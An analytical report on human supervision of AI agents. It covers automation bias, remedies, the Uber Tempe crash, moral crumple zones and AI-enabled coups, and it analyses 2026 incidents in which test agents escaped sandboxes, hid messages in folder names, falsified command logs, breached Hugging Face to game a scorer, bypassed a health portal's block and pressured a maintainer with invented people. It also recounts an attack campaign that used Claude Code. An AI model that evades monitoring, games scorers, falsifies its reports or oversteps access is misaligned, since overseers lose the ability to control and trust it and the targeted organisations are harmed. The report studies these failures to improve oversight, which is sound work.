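Planted errors are the easiest to evaluate. The company slips a known bad payment into the clerk's work and sees whether the clerk stops it. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. With one planted error a day, the company would have about 250 results a year, enough to estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within about 6 percentage points. Real frauds would provide only 25 cases, for a margin of about 20 points, and the company might never learn about the ones the clerk missed. Anthropic's experiment with testers also used planted errors, so the method works well for measurement.

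It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. Yan's participants encountered bad actions often and caught more of them than Anthropic's testers, but their task was also easier. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She mentions a study in which a computer aid made operators perform worse because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. Telling the clerk right after each test that the error was planted might prevent this loss of trust. The Volvo results suggest that somewhat less trust could even be useful.

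Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This targets automation bias and keeps people in practice. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Recording a judgement first also takes time, so the clerk could do it only for a sample of payments or the largest ones. And if the clerk is much worse than the agent at the task, as people were with the hotel reviews, the clerk's independent opinion could lead to more bad decisions unless disagreements go to someone else.

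Rotation has some experimental support. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulator study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people who took back an automated task for ten minutes noticed more of the automation's failures afterwards. Rotating between tasks can also keep each spell of watching under Bainbridge's half hour. But a clerk who has just arrived from another job doesn't know what the agent did in the past hour, so frequent rotation could reduce situation awareness as well as fatigue.

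Regular practice without AI should preserve skill. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. She added that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general ways of solving problems. Airlines also encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills. But practice alone may not be enough. In the Polish study, the doctors did an average of 34 procedures each without AI in the second period, and their detection rate was still lower than in the first. They may have needed feedback on what they had missed, which ordinary practice doesn't provide.

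A company can also separate the user from the reviewer, so that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. This helps meet Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions, because the reviewer has no deadline that depends on saying yes. The argument is sensible but has had little direct testing. One drawback is that an independent reviewer would have had to ask the user who told an agent to "clean up old branches" which branches they meant. Amazon reportedly uses a version of this remedy, requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. The senior engineers bring more skill, but they could suffer from approval fatigue if the number of changes grows.

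Several of these remedies involve recording how quickly people review, how often they refuse and which errors they miss. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Staff who know that managers count refusals may start refusing harmless actions to look careful.

### Where supervision works

Bainbridge argues that a supervisor's chances of handling a failure depend largely on time. If a plant can safely run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, a manual shutdown is feasible, and she notes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop by itself. If a failure develops within seconds (the Volvo drivers had three), only a reliable automatic response will do. Where that is impossible and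 the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant.

Frequent involvement also helps, because an operator who deals with alarms throughout the day gets practice that an idle one lacks. Waymo's remote assistants get this practice because they answer requests from a whole fleet instead of watching one car that rarely needs them. They don't have to stay vigilant between requests, and they have a little time to respond when a car has stopped to request help. They can still lack situation awareness, and the arrangement depends on the car detecting that it needs help and signalling for it, which the test car at Volvo did not do.

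Airline pilots have had decades to learn how to supervise automation that seldom fails. The Straits Times says they are helped by training in how each mode of the automation works and can fail, and by occasionally flying by hand. They also have a strong reason to pay attention because they are on board. At cruising height, they usually have more time to respond than a driver does, though they can't simply switch the aircraft off.

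Even a skilled supervisor with plenty of time cannot step in without knowing that something has failed. Bainbridge noticed that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until nobody can bring the process back under control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. AI agents often don't fail obviously. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task made up files or substituted other sources without disclosing it. An agent that was trying to avoid intervention would have even more reason to make a failure look like a success. Its supervisor would need evidence that the agent did not write, such as a separate record of which files changed and where the data went.

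## Incidents with autonomous agents, and whether an operator would have prevented them

By the summer of 2026, agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had attacked or entered computer systems without authorisation. Some had falsified the logs of their own commands, so several organisations would have benefited from a record that the agent did not write. Three of the four best-known incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. In the fourth, the agent was only looking for health statistics.

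### Four cases

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, though they could fetch software packages from an internal store. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure everything the models could do.

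The test involved tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through the package store. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access and downloaded four private code repositories. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, while OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers.

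OpenAI's staff had received warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the store, blocked the weak points they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

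The news led Anthropic to search its own records, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. Its model Claude had been doing similar exercises against fictional companies. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations:

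- In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so that it was available, and Claude used credentials from one of them, at a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
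- In the last run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks, with the developers' filters against hacking turned off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security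 monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The Australian case began in June, when OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. An agent requested information from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and the portal blocked the request. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the agent got round the restriction and opened files that were not public. The portal held aggregated statistics, and officials do not believe that the agent reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. It remains unclear exactly what permissions the agent had and what OpenAI's staff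 could see at the time.

### Would a person in control have changed the result?

The answers in the table are judgements based on these accounts, assuming that the person in control had the same briefing as the staff who ran the test.

| Case | Person carries out every action | Person approves each action | Person watches and can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Prevented | Probably stopped early, if one refusal halted the whole test | Unlikely to help with so many agents |
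| Anthropic: company with the same name | Could have happened anyway | Probably not prevented | Probably not prevented |
| Anthropic: malicious package | Probably prevented | Probably prevented | Perhaps prevented |
| Anthropic: scan of 9,000 targets | Probably prevented | Probably prevented | Probably cut short |
| AISI | Prevented | Probably prevented | Probably cut short |
| Medicare portal | Probably prevented | Depends on what the request showed | Unknown |

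Direct operation by a person would probably have prevented more of these incidents than other forms of human control. A researcher whom the Medicare portal turned away would probably have asked for the files or looked elsewhere, and an AISI employee seems very unlikely to have invented people to deceive a maintainer. Direct operation might not have prevented the incident involving the company with the same name as the fictional target, because a human tester who had read that the exercise was a closed simulation could have attacked the real website in good faith.

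But direct operation would have defeated the purpose of the three hacking tests, which were meant to measure what models can do alone. If a person had chosen every action, the results would also have reflected that person's skill. Direct operation is more realistic for the Medicare task, where OpenAI needed only an answer, though the training was presumably meant to produce a model that could find such answers without help.

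If a person had approved each step, the agents would still have made their own plans, so the tests could still have measured most of what they were meant to. How much approval would have prevented depends on what the approver saw. In the Hugging Face case, agents hid their early messages in folder names in the package store, which they had permission to use. An approver would have seen an odd request to a legitimate service. A later request to use a stranger's login details would have been much easier to refuse.

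In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, commands were falsified, so that the log showed one command when the agent had run another. An approver who relied on the same display would have approved a command the agent didn't run. METR found only small, obvious trials of this, and the agents' preparations were visible in their transcripts.

Having 700 agents attempt the same thing makes it more likely that reviewers approve at least one dangerous request, but also that they refuse at least one. If each agent makes one plainly dangerous request and reviewers refuse 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, about 605 requests get through. Since the agents shared what they learned, one might have been enough. Even a reviewer who refused 89% would let 77 through. But if a single refusal halts the whole test, it would probably stop before the seventeenth request, because the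 chance that reviewers approve 16 in a row is 0.864¹⁶, or about 10%. This assumes that each reviewer judges independently. If all the requests look equally harmless, all the reviewers may miss them.

In Anthropic's tests, an approver would have had no reason to stop Claude from trying a weak password on a company with the right name, because attacking the target was the assignment and the staff believed that every target was fictional. The malicious package was more conspicuous. To publish it, Claude needed an account, which required an email address. To get the address, Claude tried to obtain a phone number and even the money to pay for one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized from these efforts that this was no longer just an exercise.

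OpenAI says that an automated reviewer could have done the approver's job. Its product for programmers has an "auto-review" mode, which works much like Anthropic's auto mode. In preliminary experiments on some of the runs from the incident, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI was testing its own product on an attack it already knew about. No outsider has confirmed the result, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

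### How many agents one person would have had to watch

None of the organisations has said how many people were on duty. If one person can follow ten agents at once, the number of supervisors needed would have varied enormously between cases. That assumption is generous, since people often miss the actions of a single agent.

Thirteen people could have watched all 122 of AISI's runs, even if the runs had taken place at the same time. They would have had something to find, because one run in 12 went out of bounds. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The worst of the behaviour consisted of messages and code proposals over several days, which a supervisor could have read and understood. AISI says that monitoring the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

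In the Hugging Face incident, 533 of the agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. At ten agents per person, watching only these would have taken 54 people per shift, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones to watch. If 20,000 agents had been running at once, OpenAI would have needed 2,000 supervisors. Waymo can have about 43 cars per remote assistant partly because a car sends a request when it is uncertain, whereas these agents asked each other for help but not the staff. Most of the attack also took place over a weekend, and AISI's incident began on a Saturday.

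Approving the attack one action at a time would have been manageable. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of more than 17,000 events, and Dubach adds up the daily totals to 17,613. At five seconds each, one person could answer that many requests in about 24 and a half hours. But the approvers would also have had to review everything else the agents did. If 20,000 agents took 500 actions each, answering their ten million requests at that rate would take almost 14,000 hours.

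Anthropic's six runs were among 141,006, or about one in every 23,500. The clerk had an easier job, watching for one fraudulent payment in 2,000. A person who spent ten minutes on each run would need about 13 years of full-time work to review them all. Anthropic identified all three incidents within two days of starting its review, presumably by having software search the transcripts first.

METR faced the same difficulty when it investigated afterwards. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time.

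For the Medicare portal, the calculation is impossible, because OpenAI has not said how many agents took part in that training.

### Attention, containment and configuration

At OpenAI in June, the monitoring tool worked, a person looked at the alert, and that person's colleagues found the message board. They had the power to stop the run but misjudged what they had found, so a lack of attention does not explain what happened. OpenAI says its leaders responsible for incidents did not yet appreciate what the board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

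OpenAI now claims that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in, so an extra one might not have helped by itself. Another of OpenAI's changes looks more useful. Previously, the agents kept going unless somebody decided to stop them. Now teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

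The containment also failed, because the agents got out of the sandbox through weaknesses in the package store that its makers did not know about. OpenAI's policy was already to cut the sandbox off from the internet. It has since added a second, independent layer of network controls, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to let agents out.

Anthropic's sandbox had no such flaw to exploit, because the connection was open. The staff and the model both wrongly believed that it was closed, so a supervisor who shared that belief could not have corrected the model. The staff could have found the problem in seconds by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the test. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. That description is convenient for Anthropic but largely fair. It fits the four runs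 against the real company less well, because in each of them Claude eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on.

AISI had allowed its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape to get online. The institute made that choice when models were weaker, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. It had also given some agents a faulty task description that made the problem look unsolvable by permitted means. People outside the test limited the damage. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

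The maintainer is the best example of successful human review in the four cases. Maintainers know their project, can refuse a change and usually have no deadline that depends on accepting it. This one also had to judge only one proposal rather than thousands. Even so, AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases, and a more capable agent might have been more convincing.

In Australia, the portal's refusal was a form of access control, and it failed. The government's systems also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation will examine why, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI sent its first notice to a general email inbox at the agency that runs the portal. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later showed delays and worries in Canberra too.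 Faster communication would have let the government close the gap sooner, but the agent had opened the files months earlier.

### What the incidents cannot show

None of the four incidents was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people could still stop the agents once they decided to. AISI took an hour to do so, and OpenAI took longer. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The agents mostly tried to fool the automated scorer rather than the staff, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether a person could stop an agent that was resisting them. The AISI agent came closest to resisting when it edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody publicly challenged its code.

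These cases don't measure how often agents overstep, because nobody publishes a report about an agent that met a refusal and gave up. The available rates differ widely, from one run in 12 for AISI to one in about 23,500 for Anthropic, partly because AISI gave its agents internet access and Anthropic had meant to block it. Some incidents may also remain undiscovered, since Anthropic's went unnoticed for up to three months.

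The cases are also not independent. Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's incidents and AISI's, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, was involved in both the Hugging Face and AISI incidents. Most of the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release.

The three hacking tests ran without the usual safeguards, and the tasks encouraged rule-breaking. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100, and Anthropic says that its normal safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. If both are right, ordinary users face a much smaller risk, but these are the companies'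 own findings. The Medicare case gives some reason for doubt, because that agent's task had nothing to do with hacking.

According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent that thinks it is in a game may behave differently once it recognises that it isn't. One of Anthropic's three models stopped when it recognised this, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

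Most of the evidence comes from the organisations responsible. METR took no payment from OpenAI, and the two agreed on seven questions for the investigation, including one that OpenAI asked to add. But OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions as a result, beyond what it notes in the text. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it would describe the attack misleadingly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to trace such behaviour back to the training that produced it, which could take weeks or months.

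The largest gap is that there is no matched record of how often people ended up in somebody else's systems when they did the same exercises by hand or approved an agent's steps. People make configuration errors too, and they can deliberately direct the same models at the same targets. The table's verdicts about operators are therefore reasoned guesses.

A developer could test whether human approvers prevent such incidents by building a sealed imitation of part of the internet, running the same tasks with the same model, and assigning approvers to half of the runs at random. Comparing the two halves would show how many out-of-bounds actions the approvers prevented and how much they reduced the number of completed tasks.

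## Whether the risk moves to the operators

That experiment would measure how much harm approvers prevent when they are trying to prevent it. Some operators instead use AI to do harm. Others mean well but take the blame for an accident they could do little about, or suffer from the work itself. Keeping a person in control could therefore make a loss of control less likely but leave the total risk unchanged, or even raise it.

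### An attack with people in the loop

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

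Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The people chose the targets and then mostly answered requests, deciding when Claude could go from studying a network to attacking it, whether it could use stolen passwords to get further in, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to copy and sort a database, and the person needed 5 to 20 minutes.

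A person approved the steps that were hardest to reverse and software did the rest, which is close to what safety researchers recommend. The operators seem to have met three of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, since they had the power to stop the agent, knew what it was doing and followed through on their decisions. They lacked only the intention to prevent harm. Their reviews probably even improved the attack, because Claude often overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery.

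The percentages need some caution. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* says that security experts were sceptical of the account. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. It could also see only what the group did with Claude. Share of the work is also a poor measure of influence, because choosing a victim may take a minute but matter more than anything that follows.

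More human control would probably have made the campaign smaller. At its peak, Claude made several requests a second, which no person could match. An operator who spends ten minutes on each four-hour job could in theory run 24 at once, but someone who used AI only for advice would have to carry out each attack by hand. Anthropic contrasts the campaign with smaller operations it had reported that summer, in which people directed the work throughout.

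Attackers choose when their agents wait for human input. The attack group GTG-1002 had written software that ran many copies of Claude together and stopped for a person only where the group wanted it to. A permission prompt protects the operator from the agent, and the operator can usually turn it off if it is inconvenient.

Anthropic, the company that ran the model, ended the campaign. Over ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Claude's training also hindered the attackers, because Claude would not knowingly help with a crime. The operators had to pose as employees of legitimate security firms who were testing defences, and their software split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. These tricks worked for a while, so the training was a weak barrier, but the attackers would not have needed them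 with a tool that followed every instruction.

People who worry about misuse therefore want AI systems to disobey some of their operators, while people who worry about loss of control want them to obey. The two aims are compatible up to a point, because a model can decline a request and stop without forming a plan of its own or reducing anyone else's control. A model that secretly sabotaged its operator's work would be acting on its own judgement about who deserved help, and would be much harder to correct if that judgement were wrong.

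Anthropic has kept finding misuse. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, links 37 labels like GTG-1002 to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

### Taking power without willing helpers

Obedient AI might allow much worse harm than espionage. Someone who wants to seize a country by force has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because once AI systems can fight, run an administration and do research, a small group could use them in place of people who might refuse.

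They describe three ways this could happen, and in each one an AI system does exactly what somebody wants. The head of a government or an AI company could insist on AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that then spread through an army or a civil service. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or developing weapons.

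Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has a 3% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the probability that the plan stays secret is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If AI systems replace 90 of the officers, the probability rises to about 74%. These figures are only an illustration, since real officers influence one another, but they show why a country can be so well protected when a plot needs many people and each is even modestly inclined to refuse.

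People can resist an order without openly refusing it, by carrying it out reluctantly, which an obedient machine would not do. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament, lawmakers still managed to vote against the decree within three hours. The country's Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

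Human-operated designs seem to address this argument, because a leader still needs helpers if every action needs a person. Those helpers work slowly, which gives opponents time to organise. They may also fear prison, they can refuse, and a court can try them afterwards.

These protections depend on involving many people who don't all answer to the same leader, and keeping a person in the loop doesn't by itself ensure either condition. GTG-1002's operators showed that a few people can direct a lot of work when they only have to approve it. A leader who needs ten approvers instead of 100 officers can also pick the ten most loyal. The threat of a trial is weak if the plotters expect to win, because they would then control the courts. A country would keep more of its old protection if the most dangerous actions needed approval from several institutions, so that no single group could supply all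 the approvers.

Davidson and colleagues suggest other safeguards. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, let outsiders inspect those systems for hidden loyalties, and give several bodies access to the strongest ones. The first safeguard again relies on the AI disobeying its operators.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that using AI to stage a coup could lead to humans losing control of the AI. Someone who uses AI to take over a country has to trust it with the means of doing so, and can't easily have other people keep watch over it at the same time. It would then be much easier for an AI system with aims of its own to seize power for itself. If the commenter is right, misuse by an operator can lead to loss of control, so the two risks are not always separate.

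Whether human-operated tools raise or lower the risk of misuse depends on the alternative. They are safer than an equally obedient autonomous agent, because doing the same damage with them takes more people and time. They are more dangerous than a system that reliably refuses to help with serious crimes, but no current system does. The risk of misuse doesn't move from the AI to the operator in either case, since the operator of an obedient agent could already misuse it.

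### The moral crumple zone

Blame is different, because it can pass to an operator who meant no harm and had very little control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it, but harms the nearest operator, and it can happen without anyone planning it.

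One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve opened as designed and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room directly showed how much water was left, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. But managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and had told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

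Rules can create a moral crumple zone. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Under the American certification standards she cites, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, while its display indicated that the dose had not been delivered. Lawsuits and newspapers blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians couldn't have known that anything was wrong, and because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found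 the fault. Moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident makes the news immediately and people can easily picture an operator's actions.

Public opinion seems to work the same way with cars. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that participants mostly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid.

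Approval prompts could put many more people in this position. Elish mentions that in 2015 Tesla proposed to have drivers confirm each automatic lane change with the turn signal. The car would find the gap and steer, but the driver would have agreed to the change. A coding agent's permission prompt similarly leaves a record that a person approved the action. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If the command had been real, the log would have shown that each of them allowed it, but not that they had answered dozens of harmless prompts first.

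### Six seconds in Tempe

The best-documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened:

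| Seconds before impact | The driving software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
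| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency; holds back from braking for one second and gives no warning | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h), and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but could not predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this and trained its drivers to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

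Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the danger, or the driver time to respond. The driver was the main protection in an emergency, but the car did not alert her when one began.

The four seconds of confusion did more harm than the pause that followed, because by 1.2 seconds before impact there was little the software could have done. The software also limited how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, braking within that limit from then on would have reduced the speed of the collision only to about 35 mph.

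Several of Uber's earlier decisions had made safety depend more on the driver. Uber's software switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated its braking system's response to 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also used two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it removed the second so that it could run more cars. The company had no safety division, and its managers seldom looked at the videos of drivers at work.

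Vasquez failed to watch the road as her job required. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds. A driver who noticed Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact, took 1.5 seconds to react and braked as hard as the road allowed would have stopped in about 52 of the 74 metres available. The NTSB also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

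The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with complacency, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death* (2019), the board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by a company that had not put safety first. The NTSB doesn't formally assign blame, and American law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

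Prosecutors charged only the driver. They said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* adds that the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that because Uber had put her in the car alone, it was only a matter of time before something like this happened.

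The two sides never agreed on what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work phone on her knee, which displayed a messaging program that Uber's staff used, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Soon after the crash, she had told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her at the time. The distinction affects how guilty she was, because if Uber expected its drivers to read messages while they supervised a car, it was more responsible for the distraction.

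Vasquez isn't a clear example of Elish's idea. She had a working brake pedal, a clear view and three weeks' training, so she had control over the outcome, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island. But her job was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, on a loop she had completed 73 times, and decades of research had shown that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. Uber's managers had made the choices that left an inattentive driver as the last protection for anyone crossing the road, yet Vasquez was criminally charged and none of them were.

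### Can blame make operators more careful?

There is a reasonable case for naming a responsible person. Someone who expects to answer for an accident has a reason to pay attention, ask for better equipment and refuse a job that can't be done safely. Victims also need someone to complain to. Elish herself accepts that holding people accountable makes sense, because society can't hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice. American aviation rules have long made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and commercial flying has become extremely safe, although better technology and thorough accident investigations also contributed.

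Experimental evidence gives this case some support. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a simulated task with an automated aid that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report, and were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. They could improve by putting more effort into checking, without any extra power, but accountability can't help an operator whose display shows the wrong tank.

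Uber's drivers were also formally accountable, since company rules banned using a phone while driving and made dismissal the penalty. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking this rule, dismissed nine and gave the other nine more training. Managers usually checked the videos only after someone had reported a possible violation, and Uber had no record of anyone checking Vasquez's before the crash. A severe penalty is a weak deterrent when few people expect to receive it, particularly against unplanned lapses such as a wandering mind.

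After the crash, Uber began to monitor drivers' attention as they drove. It put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and cut the top speed of its tests from 45 mph to 25. Uber made these changes before prosecutors had charged anyone. They probably reduced the risk of another death much more than a conviction could have, since they would protect pedestrians even when the driver wasn't thinking about the threat of prison.

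Herzberg's family settled with Uber, and a driver could hardly have paid comparable compensation. Victims therefore benefit more when the company is liable than when only the operator is.

Shifting blame to an operator does not at first change the chance of an accident. That chance can then rise if the company concludes that it has less to fear and stops looking for faults in its own design, or fall if the person named as responsible also gets the power to act. At Uber, the head of operations was responsible for safety in addition to the main job of running the tests. It would have been better to name someone who could have kept the second driver in the car, or stopped testing until the emergency braking worked, than to name whoever was on shift.

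An employee appointed to approve thousands of an AI agent's commands a day mostly takes the blame for mistakes they can do little to prevent. The company could instead hold a manager accountable for things the manager can change, such as how many requests each approver receives, what information the requests show and how often the approver catches planted errors.

### Injury and distress

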